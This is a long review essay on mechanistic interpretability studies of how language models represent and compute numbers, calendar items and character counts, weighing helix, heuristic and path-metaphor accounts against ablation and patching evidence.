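The evidence from removing neurons is stronger. When the team removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems to which that rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and fell less on other problems. Removing neurons whose rules matched a problem lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number whose rules did not. In Pythia, removing 25 matching neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, even at the earliest training stage the team examined.

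On problems the model got wrong, the matching neurons gave the correct answer a little less support in total than on problems it got right. A shortage of rules wasn't the cause, since the problems it got wrong had slightly more matching neurons.

Nikankin and colleagues call Fourier features "only a partial view" of this mechanism, but the two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the input to an important neuron as a sum of terms such as

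cos(2π(*a* + *b* − 5)/10).

This term is largest whenever *a* + *b* ends in 5. One team would say the neuron reads the period-10 circle, and the other would say it applies the rule "the sum ends in 5". Similarly, a neuron that responds to sums between 90 and 99 could be reading the line or the period-100 circle. The rules may therefore be a more detailed description of the Clock's fourth stage.

The accounts still differ over the third stage, the one step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. On the Clock account, the model computes a position for the sum, and later neurons read it. On the heuristics account, neurons could recognise patterns in 36 and 59 directly, without needing a shared position. The helix at the equals sign doesn't settle the question. If many separate rules favour answers by range and last digit, their combined output will also vary smoothly with size and repeat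 every ten numbers, so it may look like a helix.

### A model that needs more than circles

The helix also seems to matter less in at least one newer model. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 4 12B, which accepts both text and images. They trained a subspace of 22 directions, without assuming a shape, so that swapping the model's position in it between two problems would also swap the answers. These swaps produced the complete intended answer in 69% to 86% of cases, depending on the operation (addition or subtraction) and the format (text or image).

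They then tested how much of this effect came from periodic features. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 11 directions most closely aligned with those features recovered about 84% of the full effect. In Gemma, the corresponding 11 directions recovered about 23%, and the other 11 about 7%. The full effect appeared only when the team changed both sets together. Directly steering the periodic features made the intended number Llama's top prediction 52% of the time, compared with about 5% in Gemma, which is near chance.

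Gemma probably adds differently from GPT-J, although plots of its hidden states clearly show a period-10 circle that would suggest a similar method. Juan and colleagues suggest that newer multimodal models spread numerical information across more directions. But the comparison covers only two models, Llama and Gemma, which also write numbers differently. Llama writes 95 as one token, while Gemma has to write the 9 and then the 5, so representing the whole answer in a form that the output can use at once is less useful for Gemma.

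Gemma nevertheless works out the whole answer before it starts writing. Of the 22 directions, 9 are closely tied to the choice of the next digit and 13 have no direct influence on it. When the team changed the number encoded in those 13 directions from, say, 52 to 57, Gemma still wrote the 5 first, but its top prediction for the following digit changed to match the new number in 77.6% of cases. So Gemma seems to have something like a place for 52, though circles describe only part of that place.

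The arrangement of these places is similar for text and images. A subspace trained on one worked only about half as well on the other, but a single rotation and rescaling recovered 91% of the effect. A change from 52 to 71 therefore corresponds to the same kind of shift in both, though the direction and length differ.

### One shift or many steps

Even if the Clock account is right about GPT-J, it is not obvious that adding angles counts as moving along a path. Someone who walks from 36 to 95 passes every number in between, and Lakoff and Núñez include this in their schema for motion. But a rotation by the correct angle could reach 95 without representing any of those numbers.

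GPT-J has only 28 layers, so it can't add 59 by moving one unit per layer. It also uses the same layers to add 59 as to add 1, and the proposed third stage occupies only five of them. A model could count "37, 38, 39" across many tokens of written output, but the experiments here concern answers that the model gives immediately.

The intermediate layers don't show the model moving step by step towards the sum either. Zhou and colleagues read off a provisional answer after each layer of GPT-2 XL. Between layers 20 and 30, the answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct sum, and it became exact later. The model formed a rough estimate of the sum and improved it, rather than, for 15 + 93, starting at 15 and climbing towards 108.

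Juan and colleagues looked for a single step that would turn the model's state for any answer into its state for the next number. They fitted this transformation using only text additions. On numbers left out of the fit, its result was closest to the right number 65% to 70% of the time, and it worked about equally well for subtractions and images. But it became less accurate when they applied it repeatedly, and Gemma wrote the complete next number only 9.5% of the time. The team declines to conclude that the model adds by repeating this step. Even a perfect result would mainly have shown that the numbers are regularly arranged, since any evenly spaced row has a rule for getting from one place to the next.

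A single shift is a more plausible kind of motion. In the Clock algorithm, adding 59 always turns the period-100 circle by 212.4 degrees, whatever the starting number. The motion test requires this kind of consistent shift. It also fits the path metaphor, in which addition means moving some distance away from the origin, in any number of steps. However, the evidence that GPT-J makes this shift is indirect, because nobody has found the operation that produces it.

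In the Clock, nothing obviously moves along a path, either. On a path, 36 is a place and 59 is a distance, but the Clock treats both as angles. The model copies both numbers to the equals sign and constructs a third position there, rather than moving the state at the token 36 to 95. This is closer to Lakoff and Núñez's measuring stick, which puts two lengths end to end, because joining two arcs treats both numbers alike and doesn't require anything to move.

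Videla (2026), in the informal essay *How Would You Do Math If You Only Had Matrices?*, discusses the helix alongside Lakoff and Núñez's book. He asks what would grow out of a "matrix-only body" if human arithmetic grew out of fingers, piles and spatial metaphors. His answer is a geometry of directions, rotations and periodic patterns. Videla doesn't claim that the helix is the path metaphor, and he writes that numbers in the model he studied were "not stored like beads on a wire". But a reader could easily equate the two, and we can check whether they match by using the mapping for motion along a path.

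| Path metaphor | Line in the helix | Circles in the helix |
|---|---|---|
| Zero is where the path begins | Zero is at one end of the numbers 0 to 99 | Zero is an ordinary point, shared with 100 |
| Greater means further from the origin | True | False, since 99 is next to 0 on the slowest circle |
| Addition moves away from the origin | True | Adding 59 turns the period-10 circle to the same place as subtracting 1 |
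| Adding a given number always makes the same shift | True if the spacing is even | True |

The line closely resembles a path, but GPT-J seems to rely on it least. Removing it from the patch barely reduced the effect on addition, and calculating along it alone gave mostly wrong answers. The period-100 circle is a better candidate for a path because it keeps the numbers from 0 to 99 in order and evenly spaced, although it loops from 99 back to 0. It also worked best when Kantamneni and Tegmark allowed only one circle in Pythia's helix.

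## Days, months and hours: whether models travel round the circle

Weekdays, months and hours fit on a circle because Monday follows Sunday and January follows December, unlike numbers, where 0 doesn't follow 99. A model could therefore answer "three days after Friday" by moving three places round a circle of seven, without doing any arithmetic on numbers.

### One step to the next item

The simplest movement is a single step, such as from Monday to Tuesday or from 3 to 4. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) looked for the parts of a model that take this step. They tested each attention head separately by taking the stored vector for a token such as "Monday", passing it through the model's first MLP and then the head, and converting the result into scores for possible next tokens. The head got "Monday" right if "Tuesday" scored higher than all the other days of the week.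 They called it a successor head if it got more than half of a list of numbers, number words, ordinals, days, months and letters right. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models, ranging from 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

A single head can handle all these sequences if the model represents "February" as a sum of two parts, one for "second" and one for "month". To test this in Pythia-1.4B, the team trained one linear map to extract an item's position and another to extract its sequence, then combined the position of one item with the sequence of another. On held-out pairs, the combination always decoded to the right token. The method also worked for most Roman numerals, which were absent from the maps' training data. For example, the position of VIII combined with the sequence of "January" gave "August". The exceptions were I, V and X, which the model apparently treated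 as the 9th, 22nd and 24th letters of the alphabet.

The shared position code is partly decimal. The team broke the vectors down into features and found one for each last digit. The feature for 2 is present in "2", "32" and "172", and also in "second", "twelve" and "February". A probe trained to read the last digit of numerals also gave the right digit for 94 of 102 words and letters from the other sequences. December, as the twelfth month, shares a last digit with February, so the head needs some other information to tell them apart.

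A successor head applies the same operation to every item, as the motion test requires. But the head might be a short lookup table, with rules such as "if the position ends in 2, favour positions that end in 3". Ten such rules would advance any item by one without placing 3 between 2 and 4. The two-part code is also less tidy than the decoding results suggest, because the head sometimes failed to produce the right successor when the team gave it a recombined vector.

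### The circle of weekdays

Larger steps are a better test of whether a model uses a circle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) challenged the common assumption that models represent everything along one-dimensional lines. Weekdays and months were among its counterexamples. In the hidden states for the seven weekdays, two directions together arrange the days in order round a circle, which neither direction can do alone.

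They also intervened on the weekday circle, replacing the model's own representation with positions on the circle. This can show that the model reads the day from the circle, but not how it adds three days to it, for the same reason that inserting a helix for 95 didn't show how GPT-J adds 36 and 59.

Rotation was still a natural guess, because small networks trained only on sums that wrap round do add angles on circles, and a model that already has a circle of months could do the same. To find the month six months after August, it would add 180 degrees to August's 240 and get 420, which is the same position as 60 degrees, where February is. Alternatively, it could treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and then work out that month 14 is February. Both methods give the same answer, but they lead to different predictions.

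| | Turning the month circle | Adding numbers, then converting |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the adding step | February | 14 |
| "One month after January" and "six months after August" | Same result from the adding step | Different results, 2 and 14 |
| Periods of the circles that do the adding | 12 | 2, 5, 10 and others that suit decimal numbers |
| Questions that pass December | No extra step | An extra step, where errors can occur |

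### Six months after August is fourteen

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues tested these predictions in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions about months, weekdays and the 24-hour clock. When a question moved forward by no more than one full cycle, the model answered correctly 82% of the time for months, 92% for weekdays and 97% for hours.

The team first located the step where the model combines the two parts of the question, the starting item and the number of steps. They trained subspaces of at most 16 directions so that swapping their contents between two questions would change only one part. For example, swapping the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December, two months after October. At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap either part with 93% to 99% accuracy. Just after that MLP,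 accuracy for swapping the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, but they could swap the answer as a whole. The change happened at the same point for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums such as "6 + 8 =".

Circular probes found the calendar circle throughout the layers at the token for the starting item, such as "August". At the last token, where the model does the addition, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer, "February", until layers 22 to 25. The model had already combined August and six several layers earlier.

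Swapping between different kinds of question showed that at layer 18 the model had the ordinary sum. When the team took the state from "6 + 8 =" and patched the relevant subspace into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", the 14th month counting round from January, whatever the original question was. For months, this worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly unaided. The best results were at least 40% for all three calendars.

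In the reverse patch, the team patched "six months after August" into an addition problem, and the model wrote 14. It never wrote a month. Questions with the same answer but different sums gave different numbers, so one question whose answer was March gave 3 and another gave 15. A model that had moved round a circle of twelve places would have lost this difference. The patch gave the predicted sum in just over 60% of cases, counting as correct an "echo" in which the model wrote 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the echo occurs because calendar sums are small, so the model never needs to specify the hundreds.

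The patch even worked on questions the model had got wrong. For example, the model fails to name the month twenty months after October, but patching its state into an addition problem can produce the correct sum, 30. Across the month questions the model had answered wrongly, 63% of the patches produced the correct sum. So the model often adds correctly but then fails to turn the sum into a month.

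### The same 28 neurons

Feucht and colleagues found that 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18's MLP, perform most of the layer's relevant computation. The team selected these neurons for their effect on ordinary addition, and nearly all the neurons that met the same standard for months, weekdays or hours were among them. The table shows the model's accuracy when the team switched off these 28 neurons, and when it switched off all the others in that MLP instead.

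| Task | Unedited | 28 neurons off | Only the 28 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Months, up to 12 ahead | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays, up to 7 ahead | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours, up to 24 ahead | 93% | 51% | 81% |

The neurons fall into groups that respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. None of these periods matches the 7 days of a week, the 12 months of a year or the 24 hours of a day. Each neuron pushes the hidden state in a fixed direction on the circle for its own period, and the pushes within a group add up to an arrow that points to the sum's position on that circle. For "four hours after 18:00", the arrows on the period-5 and period-10 circles both point to 2, which is correct because 22 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 or 10.

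The Clock account of addition needs the model to multiply coordinates. Each neuron in this MLP multiplies two readings of the hidden state, which helps to explain how the model could do this. When the question is about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons have one reading that depends mainly on the starting hour and another that depends mainly on the number of hours to add. One period-5 neuron, for example, combines a reading that is high when the starting hour is a multiple of five with one that is high when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. This resembles one of the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues describe, so the two accounts may also overlap in the adding step itself.

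Two of the neurons distinguish odd sums from even ones. When the team switched off only those two, probability moved from the right month to its neighbours, because nothing then separated an odd sum from the even sums beside it.

The patches are better evidence that the model uses the decimal circles than the team's steering results, which came up in the discussion of digit circles, because the patches use states the model produced itself. To steer the answers, the team had to place the state ten times as far from the centre of each circle as it normally is. Even then, steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January".

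Weekdays also fit less neatly than months or hours, because it is unclear which number the model assigns to each day. Feucht and colleagues had to assume that Monday counts as 5 to make sense of the patches, but steering worked best when they counted Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They call this messy and don't claim to understand it. Choosing a numbering after seeing the results makes a match easier to find, so for weekdays the drop from 92% to 41% is more convincing than the patches.

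### Errors when the answer wraps round

If the model moved around a circle, working out the month four months after November should be as easy as working out the month four months after January. The table groups the questions by the sum of the starting position and the number of steps, counting January and Monday as 1. A sum is in the second cycle if the count passes the end of the year, week or day once.

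| Where the sum falls | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cycle | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Second cycle | 68% | 88% | 81% |
| Third cycle | 31% | 25% | 18% |

Feucht and colleagues take the decline as a sign that these circles still have a beginning and an end for the model. The decline is suggestive, but questions with larger sums also require more steps, and people rarely write about the day thirteen days after Saturday, so a model that rotated could get worse on them too. Limiting the questions to one cycle ahead reduces this problem without removing it. Going by the published percentages, the model then got all 66 month questions right when the answer fell in the same year, but only about 52 of the 78 that passed December. The difference nearly disappears for weekdays, where the model got 20 of 21 right when the answer fell in the same week and about 25 of 28 when it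 fell in the next. The errors fit the conversion account, particularly for months, but they would not establish it without the patches.

No one has explained how the model converts 14 to February, either. It could subtract 12, or it could have learned separately that 14 goes with February. It does badly when asked explicitly for the remainder after dividing by 12, as in "What is (6 + 8) mod 12?", so it probably doesn't use a general method that it can apply on request.

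A follow-up, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), extended the month questions to sums up to 96, or eight years. Llama 3.1 8B got 36.3% of them right. The team then fine-tuned it on sums up to 24, rewarding it only for placing the starting month and the number of steps at regular positions on the decimal circles in layer 18. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, about the same as when they trained it on the correct answers instead (71.9%).

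Tidying the circles is not enough to make the model accurate. When Todd and colleagues copied the tidier positions from the trained model into the original one, accuracy rose only to 37.3%, no more than when they copied a random subspace of the same size. Copying the 16 directions that training had changed most recovered most of the improvement, so training must have altered something beyond the circles it targeted. If the original model usually adds correctly and then fails at the conversion, as the earlier patches suggest, that would explain why tidier inputs to the addition hardly helped.

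### Pushing the answer along the curve

The circle of months does eventually appear at the last token, and Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested its effect there in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked the same Llama model questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, and averaged the hidden states at layer 28 of 32 for each correct answer. They then fitted a manifold, here a smooth curve, through the averages. The curve was a closed loop for weekdays and months and open for letters and ages.

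To move the answer from Tuesday to Friday, for example, they replaced the hidden state with 50 successive points along the curve and recorded the model's output at each one. They then repeated this along a straight line between the same two endpoints. On the curve, probability passed steadily from each day to the next, through Wednesday and Thursday. On the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, which the team calls "teleportation". Near the middle of the line, the model sometimes gave more probability to unrelated tokens than to any of the days.

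They also measured how far the outputs were from those the model normally produces, and added up this distance along each path. A lower total means the outputs were more natural.

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The intermediate items appear in order, but the method partly guarantees this. The curve passes exactly through the average state for Wednesday, and a model given that state at layer 28 will very probably answer "Wednesday". A smooth curve drawn through the states for seven unrelated words, in any order, would presumably lead the model to produce those words in that order too. The better evidence for a circle is that the weekday averages already lay in sequence round a loop before anyone drew the curve.

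The comparison with the straight line is also imperfect, because the team changed only the 64 directions in which the states vary most when moving along the curve, but replaced the whole state when moving along the line. Some of the strange outputs may come from replacing the rest of the state rather than from leaving the curve.

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment backwards. They specified a series of outputs that moved smoothly from one item to another, then used an optimiser to find hidden states that would produce them. The search began from a straight line, but the path it found bent towards the curve. For weekdays, the path matched the curve with an *R*² of .77, against .42 for the straight line. For letters, the figures were .78 and .23. The match was weaker for ages, at .47 against .24. This result is harder to dismiss because the optimiser had no information about where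 the curve was.

The circle also shows in the model's uncertainty. When the answer is Friday, the model gives most of the remaining probability to Thursday and Saturday. People make the same kind of mistake, most often confusing today with yesterday or tomorrow.

### A circle that is not the route

One of the two Llama studies found that the model doesn't calculate on the calendar circle, and the other found that moving along the circle changes the answer smoothly. These findings are compatible because the studies intervened at different points in the computation. The model adds at layer 18 and has a calendar circle for the answer from about layer 22. Wurgaft and colleagues moved along the circle at layer 28, choosing a late layer so that the geometry would be complete. By then the model had already computed the answer and only had to turn it into a word.

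The months therefore lie in order on the calendar circle, and the model uses that circle to choose which word to write. But it doesn't get from August to February by moving round it. If anything rotates, it is the decimal circles, on which August is 8. A researcher who had seen only the plots and the late steering could reasonably have concluded that the model travels round the year.

Llama probably doesn't count six months ahead by taking one step six times, though the successor heads might suggest this. It combines the starting month and the number of steps in the same layer whether the question asks for one month or twenty-four.

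It is not known how far this holds for other models. Feucht and colleagues warn against assuming that the mechanism exists outside Llama 3.1 8B. Their study, the follow-up and the steering study all use that model and share several authors, so they are not independent checks. Wurgaft and colleagues looked briefly at the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and found a separate weekday circle for each range of steps. For the three ranges with the fewest steps, moving round the circle still gave the days in order, but with less certainty as the number of steps grew. This was at layer 70 of a deeper model, and the result again concerns the model's answer, not how it does the addition.

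The decimal features that Gould and colleagues found in months suggest that other models could also use numbers to work out months, as Llama does. A model that writes numbers one digit at a time, or one trained heavily on dates, might not. Llama itself might use a different method for other questions, because the experiments covered only steps forward. These studies didn't test what month comes four months before July, or how many months separate July from September, and a model could answer either in a different way. Wording matters as well. When Feucht and colleagues asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth, the model's accuracy fell to 19%.

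## Counting characters and nesting depth: positions on a curved line

Unlike the starting month and number of steps in a question about months, some quantities that a model has to track never appear in the text. Lines in emails, source code and court rulings often break at a fixed width, and a model that continues such a text has to predict the breaks. To do this, it has to track how many characters are in the current line, but its input is tokens, which don't come with their lengths.

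*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In its main example, lines hold up to 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42, which leaves 8. The next word, "aluminum", needs 9 with the space before it, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which needs only 4 and fits.

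The text doesn't mention the limit of 50 characters, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines. When the team wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, by the third line Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

### A curve through six dimensions

A linear probe could read the count from Haiku's hidden states after the second layer with an *R*² of .985, even though the counts lie on a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150 and applied principal component analysis. They needed six components to capture 95% of the variance, whereas a straight line would need only one. In the first three components, the averages formed a twisting curve that resembled a helix. The curve is still a one-dimensional manifold, because the count alone determines a state's position on it.

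The team also found ten features that each respond to one stretch of the curve. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so both were active at 50. Together, the ten reproduced the curve closely. The stretches get wider as the count grows, much as people need a larger difference to tell large quantities apart than small ones.

The count is only approximate. Probes that predicted the exact count after the second layer were typically off by about 5 characters, although later layers make the count more precise. The error is understandable because Haiku estimates the count from tokens instead of adding up characters one at a time. In the first layer, several attention heads estimate how many tokens have passed since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and then adjust the estimate if the tokens are longer or shorter than average. Heads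 in the second layer refine the result.

### Why the line curves

Models rescale their hidden states to a standard size between steps, so a state's direction matters more than its length. Points on a straight line span at most 180 degrees as seen from the origin, so 150 counts placed along it would be at most about 1.2 degrees apart on average. A model could instead give each count its own direction at right angles to the rest, but this would take 150 dimensions. It would also make 42 no more similar to 43 than to 120, so a small error could produce a very different count.

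A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise, because using more dimensions can make nearby counts easier to tell apart. Suppose the 150 counts go once round a circle, which takes two dimensions. Neighbouring counts are then 2.4 degrees apart. With six dimensions, a model could combine three circles of equal size, with the counts going round them once, twice and three times respectively. Neighbours would then be 5.2 degrees apart, and the cosine similarity between two counts ten apart (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) would fall from .91 to .63.

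The drawback is that similarity no longer falls steadily with distance. In the three-circle example, similarity is −.44 for counts 31 apart but back to 0 for counts 50 apart. Gurnee and colleagues found the same kind of rebound, which they call ringing, in Haiku. They also simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours and repelled the rest. The points settled into a rippled curve with the same ringing.

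This explains why a curve would help a model, but a curved plot of principal components is weak evidence that the model uses one. The way Haiku's attention heads operate on the curve is stronger evidence.

### Finding the space left

At each line break, Haiku stores the length of the line that just ended, and these lengths lie on a second curve. To calculate how much space is left, it has to compare a position on the first curve with a position on the second. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that make this comparison, and call them boundary heads.

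An attention head transforms the current token's state and the states of earlier tokens, and takes most of its information from the earlier tokens that match best. Gurnee and colleagues report that, before this transformation, the cosine similarity between directions on the character-count curve and the line-width curve is at most about .25. A boundary head rotates one curve relative to the other so that each count matches a slightly larger width, with the highest similarities close to 1. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width. A random head in the same layer produced almost no such pattern.

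The head could not make this comparison if the count and the width were each represented on a straight line. With one dimension each, it could only multiply the two numbers. A line of text with 42 of 60 characters filled would score 2,520 and one with 49 of 50 filled would score 2,450, so the line with more space left would be scored as fuller.

A single boundary head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, so Haiku uses about three boundary heads in a layer, each with a different offset. Their outputs add up to a third curve, on which the possible numbers of characters remaining are evenly spaced.

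Near the end of the model, the space left on the line and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, a place that needed a line break scored higher on this test than one that didn't about 91% of the time. Gurnee and colleagues think the full decision is more complicated, particularly when the next word has several tokens.

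### Changing the count

To check that Haiku uses the first curve, the team removed the six-dimensional subspace containing it from an early layer. This made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, they then replaced the part of the state that encodes 42 with the average for other counts. Changing those six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. Changing the encoding of the space left on the line, which takes only two dimensions, also altered the prediction. Both edits used this one example, so they don't show how reliably the method would work on other text.

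Gurnee and colleagues also disrupted the model's prediction of a line break by changing its input instead of its hidden states. They inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" text without changing the line lengths. Records of changes to computer code use this symbol as a separator, and it can make sense to start counting a line from there. Attention heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attended to "@@". Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few that were very disruptive mostly came from code. The count seems to depend on a starting point, as position on a path does, and a false starting point can disrupt it.

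### The same curve in other models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the curve in models that anyone can download. It found smooth, ordered curves in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, but a much weaker one in GPT-2. The largest version of GPT-2 also predicted only 19.7% of line breaks, while a Pythia model with about a quarter as many parameters predicted 63.8%. The paper suggests that the difference depends on how much wrapped text was in each model's training data. It did not test whether the models use the curve.

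Todd and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B. Removing the three directions that contain its count curve sharply increased line-breaking errors, while removing three random directions had little effect. The original model missed the correct width by 13.5 characters on average. Training it only to make the curve a more regular helix reduced the average error to 7.3. Training on the correct breaks reduced it further, to 4.6, but made the curve only slightly more regular. Copying the more regular helix into the original model barely helped, as with the months, leaving the average error at 12.9.

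Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found a similar comparison in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. When someone asks for a sentence of, say, exactly ten words, three attention heads track how close the model is to the end. The same heads track the ends of strings whose length the model has to infer. For example, after two random strings of equal length, the model normally ends a third at about that length.

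The team took prompts with strings of 30 to 50 characters and replaced the states at the closing marks of the first two strings with states from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then usually predicted that the string would end near the shorter length. Because this replaced whole states, it doesn't show that the length lies on a curve. Separate measurements did show two aligned curves, one for the stored length and one for the current position. For two of the three heads, the match was best when position and length were about equal. Two of the three researchers also worked on the Haiku study, so this is not an independent replication.

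### Place cells

Gurnee and colleagues compare their ten features to place cells, neurons in the brain's hippocampus that each fire when an animal is in a particular area. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) explains that the combination of active cells encodes the animal's location. Similarly, the two or three features active at one time show where Haiku is in a line. The team also compares features for the space remaining in the line to boundary cells, which fire at particular distances from a wall.

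The features are not neurons, though. Researchers find them with a tool that describes the model's activity using only a few features at a time, and such a tool might divide any smooth curve into overlapping stretches. Gurnee and colleagues reply that the division is probably not arbitrary, because versions of the tool with different numbers of features produced very similar stretches. But they also explain the heads' work as rotations of the whole curve, which doesn't require separate cells. The comparison helps describe how the code works, but it isn't evidence that Haiku treats a line of text as a physical place, and the researchers themselves call such analogies imperfect.

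### Brackets, indentation and tables

Bassi and Tomar tested whether other counts have the same geometry in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. Besides written numbers, they studied how many brackets are open at a given point, how far a line of code is indented, and the row and column of a table cell. As with the numbers, they counted the principal components needed to capture 90% of the variance between the average states for each value. They then replaced a token's position along the three main directions with that of a token with a different value, and measured how much this reduced a probe's accuracy.

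| Quantity | Components needed | Probe accuracy before | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 1 in all three models | 46–50% | 26–42 points |
| Table column | 1 in all three models | 86–94% | 65–83 points |
| Indentation | 2 or 3 in Gemma, about 1 in Qwen's middle layers | 90–95% | 49–67 points |
| Table row | 3 or 4 in Gemma, 1 in Qwen's middle layers | 72–82% | 58–69 points |

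Bassi and Tomar conclude that one-dimensional manifolds appear for bracket depth and table columns, only partly for indentation and table rows, and not for written numbers.

Their measure doesn't quite test this, because a one-dimensional curve can wind through many dimensions, as Haiku's does. By this measure, Haiku's character count would look less one-dimensional than bracket depth, because it needs six components to reach 95%. A straight line would produce a single component, but so would one value far from all the rest. Bracket depth looks like the second case. In the smaller Gemma model, depth 0 had its own direction, while depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical. The model may mainly distinguish being inside brackets from being outside them.

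Bassi and Tomar suggest that the simple cases are those where the token itself reveals the value. But a closing bracket looks the same at depth 2 as at depth 9, so a model has to use earlier tokens to compute the depth. Gurnee and colleagues found curves with ringing for both rows and columns in Haiku, which also doesn't fit a clear division between the two kinds of case.

The ablations show that three directions contain most of the information the probes use, since changing three random directions instead reduced the probes' accuracy by at most one percentage point. But the researchers chose the original three because the averages differ along them, so changing them was likely to make a probe fail. The researchers did not test whether these changes affected how the models closed brackets or indented code, and they say their results don't establish an effect on behaviour.

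### Is this a path that the model uses?

Haiku's character count is the strongest example so far of a path that a model uses. The counts lie in order along the curve, and changing the position on the curve changes where Haiku breaks the line, so it passes the tests of order and use. It does less well on spacing, because large counts are harder to tell apart than small ones and, because of ringing, the straight-line distance between two counts doesn't always grow with the difference between them.

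The boundary heads also provide the clearest evidence of movement along a path. Each head shifts the count curve along itself by roughly the same number of characters wherever the count starts, and researchers have located the weights that do this. Nobody has found an equivalent operation for addition in GPT-J, and Llama doesn't use its calendar circle to work out the month. But Haiku uses the shift to make a comparison. It works out the space left and compares that with the length of "aluminum", rather than moving forward from 42 by that length and checking whether it has passed 50.

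The result is also weaker evidence about numbers than it may seem. A character count is already a position along a line of text, so a model can represent it as one without any metaphor. To treat the written number 42 as a place, a model would have to assign a position to a quantity that has no location in the text. There is no comparable evidence that models use the magnitude axis for written numbers.

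## Deciding which of two numbers is larger

Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line by comparing positions on two curves. A model could compare written numbers in a similar way. A magnitude axis should suit comparison better than addition, because comparison depends only on the order of the two positions and works whether the axis is evenly spaced or compressed.

To compare 572 with 580, the model would find both positions, subtract one from the other and check the sign. If *w* is the direction of the axis and *h*₅₇₂ and *h*₅₈₀ are the two hidden states, the difference is

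*w* · *h*₅₇₂ − *w* · *h*₅₈₀,

and a negative result means that 580 is larger. A single neuron could do this once attention heads had copied both positions to the same token.

The model could instead compare digits, as children learn at school. Both numbers have three digits and start with 5, but their second digits are 7 and 8, so 580 is larger whatever the last digits are. Or it could use rules of thumb, such as "the longer numeral is larger", which works for whole numbers but not for decimals.

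These methods should produce different errors. On a magnitude axis, 399 and 400 are almost in the same place, so a little noise could reverse them, while 300 and 400 are far apart. Comparing digits settles both pairs at the first digit. Rules of thumb fail when they conflict or when none of them applies. For ordinary numerals, Levy and Geva's results favour digit comparison, because Llama 3 8B made no fewer errors on distant pairs than on close ones.

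### Distance effects in early models

Early evidence seemed to support the idea that language models represent numbers along a line. In *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023) tested six small models, including BERT and GPT-2, for the human distance effect, in which people take longer to compare two numbers that are closer together. They measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states for the numbers 1 to 9, without asking the models to compare them, and assumed that more similar states corresponded to longer comparison times in people.

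Similarity fell steadily as the numbers got further apart. When the team averaged all pairs at each distance, a straight line fitted the averages with a mean *R*² of about .95. The team also reported a size effect, in which larger numbers are harder to tell apart. This effect was strong for digits (*R*² = .84) but not for number words (.52 to .60).

The size effect is less informative than it looks, because similarity would rise with size even if the numbers were evenly spaced on a line. Shah and colleagues defined the size of a pair as its smaller number and averaged the similarity of all the pairs of each size. Pairs whose smaller number is 1 are 4.5 apart on average, but the only pair whose smaller number is 8 is 8 and 9, which are 1 apart.

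When the team arranged the numbers along a single dimension, the numbers' positions had an average correlation of only .56 with a logarithmic line, though GPT-2 reached .83 for digits. The numbers 2 and 9 were the most out of place. These results fit the later evidence for a magnitude axis, but they can't show how a model compares numbers, because no model made a comparison.

### How GPT-2 picks a later year

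Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied a task that does require a comparison. They gave the smallest version of GPT-2 sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which it should complete with a number above 32. On average, the model gave valid end years 81.7 percentage points more probability than invalid ones.

To find the components responsible for the comparison, the team changed the start year to 1701 for some of the model's components and kept the real year for the others. A component that normally favours years after 32 would then favour years after 01, including many wrong ones. This led them to a circuit, a small set of connected components. The model kept about 89% of its performance when only the circuit received the real year, but it favoured invalid years when everything except the circuit received it.

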